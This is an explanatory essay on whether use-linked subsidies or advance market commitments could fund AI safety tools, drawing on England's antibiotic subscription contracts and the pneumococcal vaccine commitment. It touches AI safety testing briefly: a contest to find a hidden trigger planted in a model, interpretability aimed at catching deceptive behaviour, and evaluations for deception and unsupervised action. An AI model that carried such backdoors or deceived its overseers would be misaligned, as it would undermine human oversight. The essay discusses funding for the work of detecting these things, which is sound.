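# Would Subsidies Tied to Use Work for AI Safety Tools as Pull Incentives Do for Antibiotics?

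## Pull incentives and the AI safety tools that sell poorly

A pull incentive is a promise to pay for a result once it exists, such as a working product or its use. Governments and charities have made such promises to drug companies for antibiotics and vaccines that ordinary sales would not pay for. More recently, a few writers have proposed the same for AI safety tools, which are products and services that help people test, understand or monitor AI systems. Some of these tools may be worth more to society than their buyers will pay, because people other than the buyers also benefit. A donor or government could try to close that gap by paying a subsidy each time someone uses such a tool.

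To work, the subsidy would have to get tools built that nobody would otherwise build, and it would also have to get developers (the companies that train AI models) to use them.

A toolmaker (the company or non-profit that makes a safety tool) deciding whether to spend, say, two years on a new product weighs the cost of those years against everything it expects to earn afterwards. It therefore cares about the total on offer and whether the promised subsidy will still be available when the tool is ready. A developer deciding whether to run an existing tool compares the price of one run with what that run is worth to it, and the toolmaker's past costs don't affect that decision. So a subsidy could double the use of an existing tool without getting a new one built, or it could get a new tool built that developers buy but rarely use.

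### Push and pull, and what triggers the payment

The older and more common way to pay for research is push funding, money paid in advance for the work itself. An owner who hires a detective by the day to find a missing cat is using push funding, because the detective earns the fee whether or not the cat turns up. An owner who puts up a poster offering £100 for the cat's return is using a pull incentive. This owner pays almost nothing until somebody brings the cat back and doesn't have to guess in advance which neighbour will find it, but does have to be able to recognise the cat.

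OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, makes much the same case for research. A funder who pays afterwards pays only for work that turned out to be valuable, and needn't judge who is most likely to succeed, which is hard because applicants know things about themselves that they can't easily prove. But researchers without savings may be unable to finance years of work on the chance of a later payment, or unwilling to take the risk, so OscarD suggests combining upfront funding with payment afterwards. Antibiotic funders already use both. CIDRAP's *Report highlights progress in efforts to incentivize antibiotic R&D* puts public and philanthropic investment in antibiotic research since 2017 at $13.75 billion, which has gone both to push schemes for early development and to pull schemes that give companies a return once a drug reaches the market.

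AI safety has far less pull funding. According to *pulling on ai safety with money*, an essay that argues for more of it, the vast majority of philanthropic money in the field is push funding, and its author had seen practically nothing written about pull funding. In a typical example of push funding, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited grant applications for work on better tests of what AI models can do. Researchers apply, staff choose which applications to fund, and the money goes out before anyone knows whether the tests will be any good.

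Pull incentives differ in what triggers payment. A use-linked payment grows as people buy or use the product more. A delinked payment rewards having the product available, however much it is used. Towns, for example, pay a fire crew the same in a year with two fires as in a year with twenty, so that the crew has no financial interest in the number of fires.

A pull incentive that comes up repeatedly in proposals for AI is the advance market commitment (AMC), a binding promise to subsidise purchases of any product that meets a set specification. The promise is made before the product exists or before anyone has built the capacity to produce it. The best-known AMC, for pneumococcal vaccines, was use-linked because donors added money to the price of each dose.

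A use-linked subsidy can go to either the seller or the buyer. Suppose a toolmaker needs $100 for each run of a test to recover its costs, and a developer will pay at most $60. With a top-up, the developer pays $60 and the donor pays the toolmaker the other $40. With a refund, the developer pays the full $100 and the donor later gives it back $40. The net payments are the same, but a refund requires the buyer to find the whole sum first and then claim part of it back, while a top-up leaves the claiming to the seller. The donor also has to trust the seller's records for a top-up and the buyer's for a refund.

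Proposals for AI include both forms, though rarely under these names. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends AMCs and tax credits for companies that adopt AI systems whose workings people can understand. These credits are refunds, since the company spends first and recovers some of the money through its tax bill.

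### What the tools do

Interpretability tools are one of the two kinds of safety tool that matter most here. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand the inner workings of a model, including why it produced a particular output. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists compares it to an MRI scan, which shows processes that an observer can't see from outside. These tools are needed because a language model computes its answers with billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no engineer wrote down what any of them stands for.

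An interpretability tool typically records which parts of the network respond as the model reads a prompt, then sorts those responses into "features", patterns that tend to appear together with one recognisable idea. A common sorting method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split the model's activity into separate pieces. A researcher can then check whether the model uses a feature by suppressing it and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

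Monitor, an interface from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, is one example. It shows users which concepts are active inside a language model as the model writes, and lets them strengthen or weaken those concepts. The laboratory's tools rely on a large pipeline of "interpretability agents", AI systems that experiment on another model's internals, which a researcher would otherwise do by hand.

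It is unclear how much tools like this add to safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that researchers have made substantial progress in finding features and using them to change a model's behaviour. But many of them assume that understanding a model makes it safer, which the review finds largely untested. It also raises the question of whether other methods could do the same safety jobs, such as catching deceptive behaviour, just as well. A subsidy would therefore pay for an outside benefit (the part of a tool's value that goes to people other than the buyer and seller) that nobody has yet measured.

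An evaluation tests from the outside what a model can do or tends to do. Open Philanthropy uses the word to cover the conditions of the test, the set of tasks, the method of grading and the way the tester reports the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists dangerous capabilities that evaluations test for, including knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, skill at manipulation and deception, the ability to do AI research, and the ability to act without supervision.

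The research group METR currently runs tests of this kind, giving AI agents realistic tasks to complete on their own and measuring how well they manage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model might do. Current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability, so buyers should know the limits of this product too: a clean result from a subsidised evaluation would still leave a good deal unknown.

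Many of these tools are narrow, meaning that they were built for one risk or one kind of model. A test of whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent is narrow, and so is an interpretability program that works only on one family of models. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for combining dangerous-capability tests, criticises the closest earlier work, including METR's evaluations and the developers' own reports, as tied to one vendor, limited to a single capability, or impossible to merge into one profile of a model. A narrow test may be the only good test for its risk, but it has fewer likely customers, which is one reason it might sell poorly even if it works.

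### The proposal for an AI safety AMC

Several writers have mentioned the AMC as an instrument for AI safety but have said little more about it. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists lists it alongside grants, prizes and a scheme under which federal agencies would be the first buyers of interpretability platforms. Bengio and colleagues include it among the incentives that policymakers could offer for societal resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harms. They reason that the benefits are diffuse, so each party on its own tends to invest too little, which would also apply to safety tools. A reader commenting on the forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* reports that a group is thinking about an AMC for "AI safety credits", but doesn't explain what a credit would be.

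The most explicit argument for pull funding of AI safety tools appears in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with money and careers. The post was written for an essay competition run by Manifund, a charitable funding platform, which asked what systems might manage a large expected increase in donations. A stock-market listing of the AI developer Anthropic could release very large sums, because its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The author cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious grantmaking in AI safety, and adds that three investigators at Coefficient Giving assessed more than $140 million of technical safety grants in 2025. Push funding needs more staff as the money grows, but the author argues that pull funding mostly needs a clear target and the money to reward meeting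 it.

This argument is about a shortage of people to give money away, and it would hold even if every safety tool sold well. The separate argument, that some tools are worth more than their price, appears more briefly in the post, where the author discusses products that existing funding handles badly because they fall between research and commerce. The examples are interpretability tooling that works at scale, systems for third-party audits, and secure computing clusters with verified safety properties. For these the author suggests an AMC, under which donors top up the price for "the first $X of usage" by qualifying laboratories if a toolmaker builds something that meets a specification.

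That sentence describes a top-up paid to the toolmaker and tied to use. Donors publish a specification beforehand, any toolmaker who meets it is eligible, and the payment stops after a first tranche of use. The sentence does not specify most of the contract, which is unsurprising in a short essay whose author disclaims expertise in managing funds.

The largest gap is the specification, which would be hard to write for interpretability today because different methods use incompatible measures of success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposed a common framework with five dimensions in November 2026, but this is far from an agreed standard. Even the Federation of American Scientists memo, which favours AMCs, acknowledges that standardised metrics for interpretability may be premature. OscarD thinks some interpretability problems would suit a prize because a judge can easily check the answer,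 and gives the example of a $50,000 contest to find a hidden trigger that the organisers had planted in a model. But OscarD also worries that the field may change direction within a year and make a detailed specification outdated. OscarD suggests an AMC for a set number of hardware devices that would let a data centre run AI models but not train new ones. Donors can count devices and test them against a fixed list of requirements.

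The post also leaves the price open, and its use of "usage" is ambiguous in a way that affects how much donors would pay. In the earlier example, the test costs $100 a run and donors pay $40 of it. If X is 10 million and "usage" means everything the toolmaker takes in, the tranche covers 100,000 runs and costs the donors $4 million. If "usage" means only the donors' money, the tranche covers 250,000 runs and costs them $10 million. The post doesn't specify a price for after the tranche runs out, although its account of the vaccine AMC includes the low price that poor countries paid later.

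The forum proposal doesn't define a qualifying laboratory. Government testing institutes and university groups might count, or the offer might extend only to the largest developers. Audit tools are a harder case because an outside auditor runs the tool on a developer's model, so it isn't obvious whose use the donors would be subsidising. If Anthropic qualified, money from its co-founders would lower Anthropic's testing costs. OscarD, writing about prizes, suggests that clear criteria and independent judges would reduce the reputational risk of money from AI company staff, and the forum proposal would presumably need something similar.

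The author also doesn't say what counts as one use or who would check. A company can run software ten thousand times overnight at little cost, whether or not it has a good reason to. The author also names Goodfire as a company working on interpretability tooling at scale, so donors would have to ask how much of the use they paid for would have happened anyway.

The leading antibiotic schemes pay regardless of use. Under NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, for example, a company receives a fixed annual fee no matter how many patients take its drug. The proposal for safety tools would tie every payment to use, so the analogy with antibiotics needs care.

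## How fixed-fee subscriptions pay for antibiotics that are rarely used

Health services began paying for some antibiotics regardless of use because doctors deliberately use the best new ones as little as possible. An antibiotic kills the bacteria that are sensitive to it and spares any that can resist it, and the survivors multiply. The more often doctors prescribe a drug, the sooner it stops working. Hospitals therefore practise antimicrobial stewardship, which includes keeping new antibiotics for patients whom the older ones wouldn't cure. ("Antimicrobial" is the wider term, and also covers drugs against fungi and other microbes.)

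### Why a valuable antibiotic earns little

Stewardship restricts the use of new antibiotics, which is good medicine but leaves the company that made the drug with few sales. The UK government's *UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan* (2025), a report on the first year of that plan, gives these restrictions as the reason new antimicrobials are a poor investment. Hofer and Hampson (2023), in *Proposals for a Novel UK Antimicrobial Subscription Model*, add that courses of treatment are short. A resistant infection may need ten days of treatment, whereas a person with high blood pressure may take a pill every day for thirty years. Hofer and Hampson also note that new antibiotics compete with older and often cheaper ones, and that more candidate drugs fail in development.

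Many large drug companies have stopped developing antibiotics, and some smaller ones have gone bankrupt. The American company Achaogen won approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018, sold less than $1 million of it that year, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

Merck's withdrawal of Recarbrio from the United States in 2026 is harder to interpret. American regulators had approved the drug in 2019 for adults with certain serious infections and no other treatment. Merck attributed the decision to a review of its products and didn't mention sales. In CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*, Henry Skinner, who runs the AMR Action Fund, linked the withdrawal to a market in which new antibiotics are rarely used and bring in little money. But the hospital doctor Brad Spellberg told CIDRAP that Recarbrio hardly differed from several rival drugs and "was never going to be used".

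A fixed fee might have kept a useful drug on sale, if Skinner is right. But if Spellberg is right, the buyer would have paid Merck every year for a drug that doctors had little reason to prescribe, whereas paying per use would have cost almost nothing. A buyer who pays regardless of use can end up paying for a product nobody wants, so it has to judge for itself whether the product is worth having.

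Low use would matter less if each sale reflected everything the drug was worth, but much of the benefit goes to people who never take it. NHS England, the body in charge of the health service in England, lists five benefits of this kind:

- Spectrum value comes from replacing drugs that also damage the body's harmless bacteria.
- Transmission value comes from stopping an infection before it spreads to others.
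- Enablement value comes from making surgery, chemotherapy and other risky procedures safe enough to go ahead.
- Diversity value comes from having several treatments in use, which slows resistance to each of them.
- Insurance value comes from having a drug ready in case the existing ones fail.

A woman who has chemotherapy and never gets an infection still benefits from the antibiotic in the hospital pharmacy, because her doctors might not have risked the treatment without it. No one buys a dose for her, so the antibiotic's maker earns nothing from that benefit.

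Charging more per dose wouldn't solve this. Suppose 200 patients in England need a new antibiotic each year and the company needs £10 million a year from the country. It would have to charge £50,000 per patient. The company would then have a strong reason to seek more patients, including some who might do just as well on an older drug, and a hospital paying £50,000 from its own budget might hesitate to treat a patient who really needed the new one.

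A top-up covering most of the £50,000 would help the hospital, but the company would have just as much incentive to oversell. The top-up would barely change how much of the drug doctors used if they kept to the stewardship rules, and it would speed up resistance if they relaxed them. Per-dose subsidies suit vaccines better because donors want more people to be vaccinated.

### The two contracts of 2022

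The United Kingdom was the first country to pay for antibiotics through subscriptions based on their estimated value. *Lessons learnt from the UK project to test new models*, by NICE, NHS England and the health ministry (DHSC), describes the pilot. NICE is the public body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the NHS. In July 2020 NHS England invited bids for two contracts, one for a drug new to the market and one for a drug already on sale for two or three years. That December it chose Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. The subscription payments began in July 2022, after NICE had assessed the drugs' value.

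The NHS pays each company a fixed annual fee of up to £10 million per drug. The contracts cover only England and run for three years, with an option to extend them to ten.

Hospitals still order the drug and pay an agreed, confidential price for each pack. Every quarter, NHS England subtracts what they spent from the fee it owes the company. An annual fee of £10 million is £2.5 million a quarter. If hospitals buy £300,000 of the drug in a quarter, NHS England pays the company the remaining £2.2 million. If they buy £900,000, it pays £1.6 million. The company receives £2.5 million either way, so it gains nothing by selling more.

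The seller's income therefore no longer depends on use, though the buyer still pays a price. People who attended workshops on the pilot wanted the NHS to check that this price wasn't pushing doctors to prescribe too much or too little. A donor who wanted an AI safety tool to be used more could also set the seller's income and the buyer's price separately, by paying the toolmaker a fixed fee and letting developers run the tool for free.

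In return for the fee, companies must guarantee supply, follow good stewardship and manufacturing practice, and watch for emerging resistance. They also had to commit to stop basing their sales staff's pay on the volume sold. Some workshop participants wanted to require companies to do this before bidding.

The pilot's records of use were weak. The NHS planned to rely on forms that doctors fill in when they prescribe expensive drugs, but the forms weren't compulsory for the pilot's two drugs, so the workshop participants expected many gaps. Such gaps make it hard to tell whether doctors are following the guidance, but they don't affect what the NHS owes, because the fee is fixed. If payment depended on use, they would also make it hard to work out how much the NHS owed.

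A fixed fee also puts the risk of unexpectedly high demand on the company. In a large outbreak, hospitals might need far more of the drug than planned, and the company would have to make it all for the same fee. When NHS England later consulted on a permanent scheme, several respondents warned that a company couldn't fulfil its contract if a surge in demand pushed the cost of supply above the fee.

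### How NICE valued the drugs

NICE normally measures a medicine's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. NICE usually counts only the QALYs gained by the people who take the drug and, sometimes, their carers. For the two antibiotics, it tried to count the gains to the whole population, which no assessment body had attempted before.

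The academic group that built the model had no clinical trials or patient records it could apply to infections resistant to many drugs. It therefore started from laboratory tests of how well each drug slows the growth of particular bacteria, and used published evidence and expert opinion to estimate what those results would mean for patients. The model left out part of the five wider benefits, so a NICE committee added its own allowance for them.

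With each QALY valued by NICE at £20,000, the final estimates for both drugs exceeded the £10 million cap, which corresponds to 500 QALYs. The assessment confirmed that the drugs were worth at least the fee, but it didn't set the fee. The NHS had announced the cap before the companies submitted their final bids. It had calculated the cap by taking published estimates of the worldwide payment that would make developing a new antibiotic worthwhile and scaling them down to England's share of the pharmaceutical market.

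So the pilot produced two figures, the drug's value to the public and the amount a company needs to develop it. Paying less than the company needs won't attract it, and paying more than the drug's value wastes public money. According to the workshop report, taxpayers could take the gap between the two figures as assurance that the NHS wasn't overpaying despite large uncertainties in the model, while companies could conclude that they weren't getting the full value of their products.

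The assessment took more work than expected. Academics at the workshops thought it would take years of research to develop methods for repeating it reliably. Participants also warned that some of the five benefits overlap (diversity and insurance, for example), so a fuller model might count the same gain twice. A donor trying to value an interpretability tool would have less evidence to work from, and no agreed equivalent of the laboratory tests.

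### Points and payment bands

For the permanent scheme the NHS gave up trying to estimate QALYs for each drug and turned to a scoresheet. NHS England proposed 17 criteria in July 2023, in three groups. Effectiveness and unmet medical need carries 45 per cent of the total, benefits to the health system 30 per cent and pharmacological benefits 25 per cent. A panel gives the drug up to 100 points on each criterion, multiplies by that criterion's weight within its group and then by the weight of the group, and adds up the results:

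total score = sum over all criteria of (group weight × criterion weight × points)

For instance, the criterion for activity against the World Health Organization's priority bacteria has a weight of 0.27 within the first group. A drug that works against all three bacteria in the "critical" class gets 100 points, which adds 0.45 × 0.27 × 100, or about 12 points, to its total. A drug that works only against the highest-scoring of the three gets 36 points, which adds about 4. The experts who set these weights picked the criterion they thought most important, rated the others against it, and then met to agree on common values.

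A drug's total score determines its annual fee. Under the 2023 proposals, a drug would earn £5 million a year from England for 50 to 59 points, £10 million for 60 to 69, £15 million for 70 to 79, and £20 million for 80 or more. The company would get no contract for a drug that scored below 50. A drug that scored 70 instead of 69 would therefore earn another £5 million a year, or £75 million over 15 years, the longest contract the proposals allow.

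Of the 49 people and organisations that responded to the consultation, 95.5 per cent supported the purpose of the scheme, but many had doubts about the scoring. Some thought the thresholds were too simple, and many expected very few drugs to reach the top band. Others said the system might disadvantage narrow drugs that target only one or two kinds of bacteria, unless the need for them was very high. A scoring system for safety tools could disadvantage narrow evaluations in the same way.

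Respondents also objected to the evidence the NHS wanted. Few patients have the most resistant infections, so a trial can't easily enrol enough of them to show that a new drug works better than the old ones.

### Whether the money is large and certain enough

The UK makes up 3 per cent of the global antibiotics market, according to the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. If the £10 million annual cap is also 3 per cent of what a company needs, the company needs about £330 million a year worldwide for a single drug, or £3.3 billion over ten years. This is only an approximation, because the NHS used England's share of the market for all medicines. Even so, it means nearly all the money has to come from outside the UK.

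Hofer and Hampson interviewed nine people who make or influence investment decisions in this field, in a study funded by the British drug industry's trade association. The interviewees thought that £15 million or £20 million a year would be enough as England's part of a worldwide incentive, but that £5 million or £10 million wouldn't. By that standard the pilot paid too little. They didn't expect the UK scheme to work alone, but thought it could if the EU and the United States also acted. Nine interviews are a small sample, and drug executives have an interest in higher fees. Still, these are the people whose decisions the scheme has to change, and the two from large financial institutions said they wouldn't routinely take such incentives into account.

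The interviewees worried about the certainty of the payments as well as their size. A company commits its money years before the NHS agrees to pay anything, and the criteria may change before the drug is ready. Under the 2023 proposals, the first contract would last only three years, and the NHS could later move the drug to a lower band or cancel the contract. This exposes the company to hold-up, where a buyer can force the price down once the seller has spent money on development. Investors wanted ten-year contracts and thought five years might be an acceptable compromise. Opinion in the public consultation was more mixed. Some respondents liked the flexibility of three years, and others feared that a long contract would weaken the incentive to keep innovating.

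NHS England published the details of the permanent scheme in May 2024 and opened the first round of bidding that August, according to NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*. The latest official account of progress, the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK 5-year action plan for AMR* (2026), came out on 4 December. In it, the government said contracts will begin in 2027, more than two years after bidding opened, according to Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026). A large company can wait that long for its first payment, but a small one with a single product may not survive the delay.

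The National Audit Office reported in 2025 that the permanent scheme would cost an estimated £1.9 billion over 16 years. That averages about £119 million a year, enough for roughly twelve drugs at £10 million a year each or six at £20 million.

Smaller companies face other obstacles. They have to hold months of stock, some of which may expire before anyone needs it, and show that their finances are sound. Small biotechnology companies now do most of the work on new antibiotics, and Hofer and Hampson's interviewees thought some of the eligibility rules could shut out small firms and so weaken the incentive.

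### Schemes in other countries

Sweden began piloting guaranteed minimum revenues in 2020, and Japan began trying them in 2023, starting with cefiderocol. Hospitals buy the drug as usual, and if sales fall short of an agreed minimum, the state pays the difference. With a guarantee of €1 million and sales of €300,000, for example, the state would pay €700,000. As in England, another sale adds nothing to the company's income until sales reach the minimum, but after that the company keeps the proceeds of each further sale and so has a reason to sell more. Sweden designed its guarantee mainly to keep existing drugs available in a small market, and a guarantee large enough for that can be far too small to pay for research.

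The United States has no national subscription, though its contribution matters most because it spends so much on health care. The PASTEUR Act would create one. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development* reports that the bill, first introduced in 2020, had not passed by the summer of 2026.

The European Union adopted a package of pharmaceutical laws on 25 November 2026 that includes two instruments for antibiotics, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*. One is a voluntary subscription scheme for member states, which guarantees a company revenue or purchases over several years, with payment wholly or partly independent of sales. Its effect will depend on how many governments join and how much they pay.

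The other instrument is a transferable exclusivity voucher. A company that develops a priority antibiotic receives the right to extend another medicine's market exclusivity. It can use the voucher on one of its own products or sell it to another company. Health services and patients who buy that other medicine pay for the reward, because they wait longer for cheaper copies. The voucher is worth more if the other medicine sells well, regardless of how much the antibiotic is used. Governments don't have to budget for the reward, but they also can't fix its size in advance as the NHS does with its bands.

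These schemes support new research only if the payments from different countries are large enough in total. A company that qualifies in Britain but not in the EU gets a fraction of the total it was counting on, so Hofer and Hampson's interviewees wanted governments to reward the same kinds of drug. The Access to Medicine Foundation (2026), reporting on a March 2026 meeting, named the UK subscription, work under Sweden's new strategy and the EU voucher, and called for more incentives alongside them.

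### What the schemes have achieved

A subscription can keep an existing drug on sale, and it can persuade companies to develop new ones. The English contracts were much better suited to keeping drugs on sale. Both drugs already existed when NHS England chose them, so the fees can't have caused their development. But the contracts give the companies both a reason and a duty to keep supplying English hospitals when sales are low.

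The subscriptions can encourage research only if other companies see the NHS paying and expect it to pay them too. Every investor Hofer and Hampson interviewed thought that the UK proposals sent an important signal to other countries. But this doesn't show that investment rose, and participants in the NHS workshops suggested asking the industry whether the pilot had led companies to put more money into antimicrobials.

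NHS England was calling the pilot a success in July 2023, a year after payments began. In *Why is the UK subscription model for antibiotics considered successful?* (*The Lancet Microbe*, 2023), Glover, Singer and colleagues objected that they could find no public evaluation, no measures of success set in advance and little evidence beyond the spending itself. They also argued that the NHS had overpaid for drugs already on the market and that little of the benefit would reach the small companies doing most of the research. They put the total cost at £200 million, treating the contracts as guaranteed for ten years with a break clause after three. The NHS describes them as three-year contracts that it may extend, which would limit the initial commitment to £60 million.

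The critics are right that NHS England declared success too early if success means more research. They acknowledge that useful data could not have appeared within a year, so a verdict of failure would also have been premature. NHS England has a better case if success means showing that a health service can value an antibiotic, agree a fixed fee and sign a contract. Nobody had done that before, and the people at its workshops, including industry representatives and academics, were unanimous in their support. When NHS England summarised the responses to its consultation, it again spoke of building on the pilot's success but offered no evidence of new research.

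Official reviewers have since supported the idea but been cautious about its effects. In *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee calls the subscription model "world-leading". The National Audit Office asked the government to explain how it would track and publish the results, including any effect on research. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government ‘a long way off’ from meeting targets to control AMR infections*, the auditors found the effects uncertain because the UK is a small part of the world market and companies remain free not to invest.

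The World Health Organization counted 97 antibacterial products in clinical development worldwide in 2023 and 90 in 2025. This decline is weak evidence about subscriptions, because most of those products entered development before the English contracts existed, and England was offering only a few per cent of the money needed. A fairer test would be to look at the decisions companies make once the permanent contracts start in 2027, though any resulting drug would take years more to reach patients.

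## How an advance market commitment pays for each dose

Unlike the English antibiotic contracts, an advance market commitment ties a company's income to the number of doses it sells. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine* for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which offer drug companies little prospect of profit because they mostly affect people in poor countries.

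### The parts of the design

The Center for Global Development, the think tank that published the first detailed plan for an advance market commitment, gives an example in its outline *Structure and arrangements*. The company would receive $15 for each treatment, $1 from the country using the vaccine and $14 from donors. The offer would cover the first 200 million treatments. A company that sold them all would receive $3 billion, $2.8 billion of it from donors.

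The top-up is meant to make research worthwhile. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) gives several reasons why companies expect too little from ordinary sales. The buyers are poor, and people who skip the vaccine still benefit when others' vaccination slows the spread of the disease. Companies also face political pressure to lower the price once a vaccine exists.

In exchange for the top-up, the company agrees to keep supplying the vaccine at a capped price, close to the cost of production, after the donors' money runs out. Without the cap, a country could build a vaccination programme around subsidised doses and then face a price it couldn't afford.

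The qualifying specification defines what the vaccine must achieve but not how, so donors can promise the money without first choosing a company.

Requiring the country to pay $1 shows whether anybody wants the product. A vaccine might meet the specification and still be useless, for instance because it needs colder storage than rural clinics have. If health ministries won't spend $1 on a dose, the donors don't pay their $14 either.

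Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, call this co-payment a "kill switch" and explain why donors shouldn't control it. If donors could reject a vaccine by interpreting the specification very strictly, companies would worry that donors might change their minds and leave them unable to recover their investment. Donors might also be too lenient. In the paper's model, the fund can't be spent on anything else, so the donor and the company can both gain by accepting a useless vaccine and splitting the money. A country that bought a useless vaccine would lose its own money and gain nothing. Requiring AI developers to pay part of the price of a safety tool would provide the same test of usefulness, which would be lost if they got the tools for free.

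### Why the promise has to come first

The AMC is mainly a remedy for hold-up. Suppose a company can spend $200 million on a factory that will make 100 million doses over its lifetime, and each dose then costs $2 to produce. The factory adds another $2 per dose, so the company needs $4 per dose to break even. The only large buyer is an aid agency, which values each dose at $10. Before the company builds the factory, a price of $5 would suit both sides.

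Once the factory is built, the company can't recover the $200 million it spent, so it is better off selling at any price above the $2 production cost than leaving the factory idle. Each dose is worth $10, which leaves $8 to bargain over. If the agency bargains hard enough to keep 80 per cent of that, the price will be $3.60. Since each dose costs $4 once the factory is included, the company loses 40 cents a dose, or $40 million altogether. The company can foresee this, so it never builds the factory, and nobody gets the vaccine.

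Kremer and colleagues put the problem in general form. Call the production cost of a dose *c*, its share of the factory's cost *κ*, and the fraction of the bargaining gain that the company keeps *β*. A donor who owned the factory would add capacity as long as another dose was worth at least *c* + *κ*. A company that has to bargain afterwards stops sooner, when the value of another dose falls to

*c* + *κ*/*β*

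In the example, the donor would keep building until another dose was worth only $4. A company that keeps a fifth of the gain needs each dose to be worth 2 + 2/0.2 = $12, so it builds nothing if a dose is worth $10. A company that keeps half needs each dose to be worth $6, so it would build a factory, but one too small to reach people for whom a dose is worth $5.

A promised top-up raises the company's earnings by less than its face value, because the agency can respond by offering less of its own money. If donors commit $2 a dose, the company and the agency have $10 to divide instead of $8, and the company's fifth rises from $1.60 to $2, just enough to cover the factory. But the donors have spent $200 million to cover a $40 million shortfall, and the agency's own payment has dropped from $3.60 to $2 a dose. A large AI developer could bargain in the same way with a toolmaker whose product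 donors subsidise. The vaccine contracts described below left less room for this because they fixed the whole price of a dose as well as the top-up.

The promise must also be hard to take back. If donors can spend unused money on something else, every dollar they pay the company is one they can't spend elsewhere, so they will bargain as hard as they would have without the AMC. In the model, such a fund gives the company no extra incentive to invest.

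### How a sole supplier can collect the whole fund

Even a binding promise can leave the world short of doses. If a $1.5 billion fund pays a top-up of $3.50 per dose, it covers about 430 million doses. A sole supplier with a factory that makes 200 million doses a year will collect the whole fund in a little over two years. With a factory a quarter of the size, it will collect the same amount in about eight and a half years. If the money left in the fund earns interest that the supplier eventually receives, waiting costs it nothing, and building the smaller factory saves it three-quarters of the cost of the larger one.

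Kremer and colleagues proved that in these conditions the subsidy has no effect on capacity at all. If *F* is the size of the fund, the company's profit at any given capacity is

profit without the AMC + *βF*

The added term is the same for a large factory as for a small one, so the company chooses the capacity it would have chosen anyway.

They fix this by tying each company's share of the fund to the supply it commits to. With a target of 200 million doses a year, a company that commits to 50 million can collect only a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. To collect all $1.5 billion, it must commit to all 200 million. The added term becomes *βF* multiplied by the company's share of the target, so it grows with capacity.

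Snyder, Begor and Berndt simulated both designs in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, using figures close to those of the real vaccine scheme. With the money tied to committed supply, a sole supplier made 200 million doses a year, and the programme's net benefit was $9.1 billion. Without that tie, it made 55 million and the net benefit was $1.7 billion. Competition narrowed the difference. Two rival suppliers made 187 million doses between them without the tie, and three met the whole target. But in a later model by Kremer and colleagues, which treats bargaining differently, a subsidy without the tie adds no capacity however many companies take part, as long as they all run at full capacity.

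A stricter design can also deter companies from taking part. When Snyder and colleagues raised the fixed cost of capacity from $4 to $10 a dose, the supplier refused to take part under the stricter design and produced no doses, but it still produced 32 million a year under the looser one.

Unlike a vaccine maker, a software toolmaker can serve additional customers at little extra cost. The capacity problem would matter most for evaluations that use scarce expert time or computing power on every run.

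### Close and distant targets

These results concern what Kremer and colleagues call technologically close products, for which most of the research is finished and the company still has to decide how much capacity to build. A technologically distant product doesn't exist yet, so the company first has to decide whether to develop it, which depends on the total reward. Suppose the research would cost $500 million, the company expects $300 million from ordinary sales, and it would keep half of any fund. A $400 million fund is then enough to start the work, even if it pays a simple top-up on each dose that doesn't increase capacity.

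Near the end of a product's development, a company knows its production costs much better than donors do and can exaggerate them. Many years earlier, neither side knows the costs, so a distant product can be cheaper to support even though it needs more research. But nobody can write a complete specification for a product that doesn't exist yet, so the buyer's co-payment matters far more for a distant product than for one whose quality is already known.

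In AI safety, software that runs existing tests on many models would be a close target. A tool that reliably detected deception inside any model would be a distant one, and donors would find it much harder to describe in a contract.

### The pneumococcal pilot

Kremer and Glennerster designed the AMC for vaccines that were far from being developed, but donors first tried it on one that was close. Christopher Snyder, who helped design the pilot, explained why in Statecraft's interview *How to Shape a Market*. Even if an AMC had doubled the chance of a malaria vaccine from 10 to 20 per cent, there would most likely still have been no vaccine, and the scheme would have looked like a failure.

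Vaccines against pneumococcus were much closer to being ready. This bacterium is the leading cause of severe pneumonia, and at the time it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year. Rich countries already had a vaccine against seven strains. GSK and Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, had vaccines in late-stage development that covered more of the strains found in poor countries.

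In 2007 the Gates Foundation and the governments of Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the UK pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009. Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts with a price cap of $3.50 a dose. On the advice of an expert group that included Kremer, Levin and Snyder, each company's share of the fund depended on how much it committed to supply. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to *X* million doses a year could collect *X*/200 of the fund. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, which entitled each company to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million.

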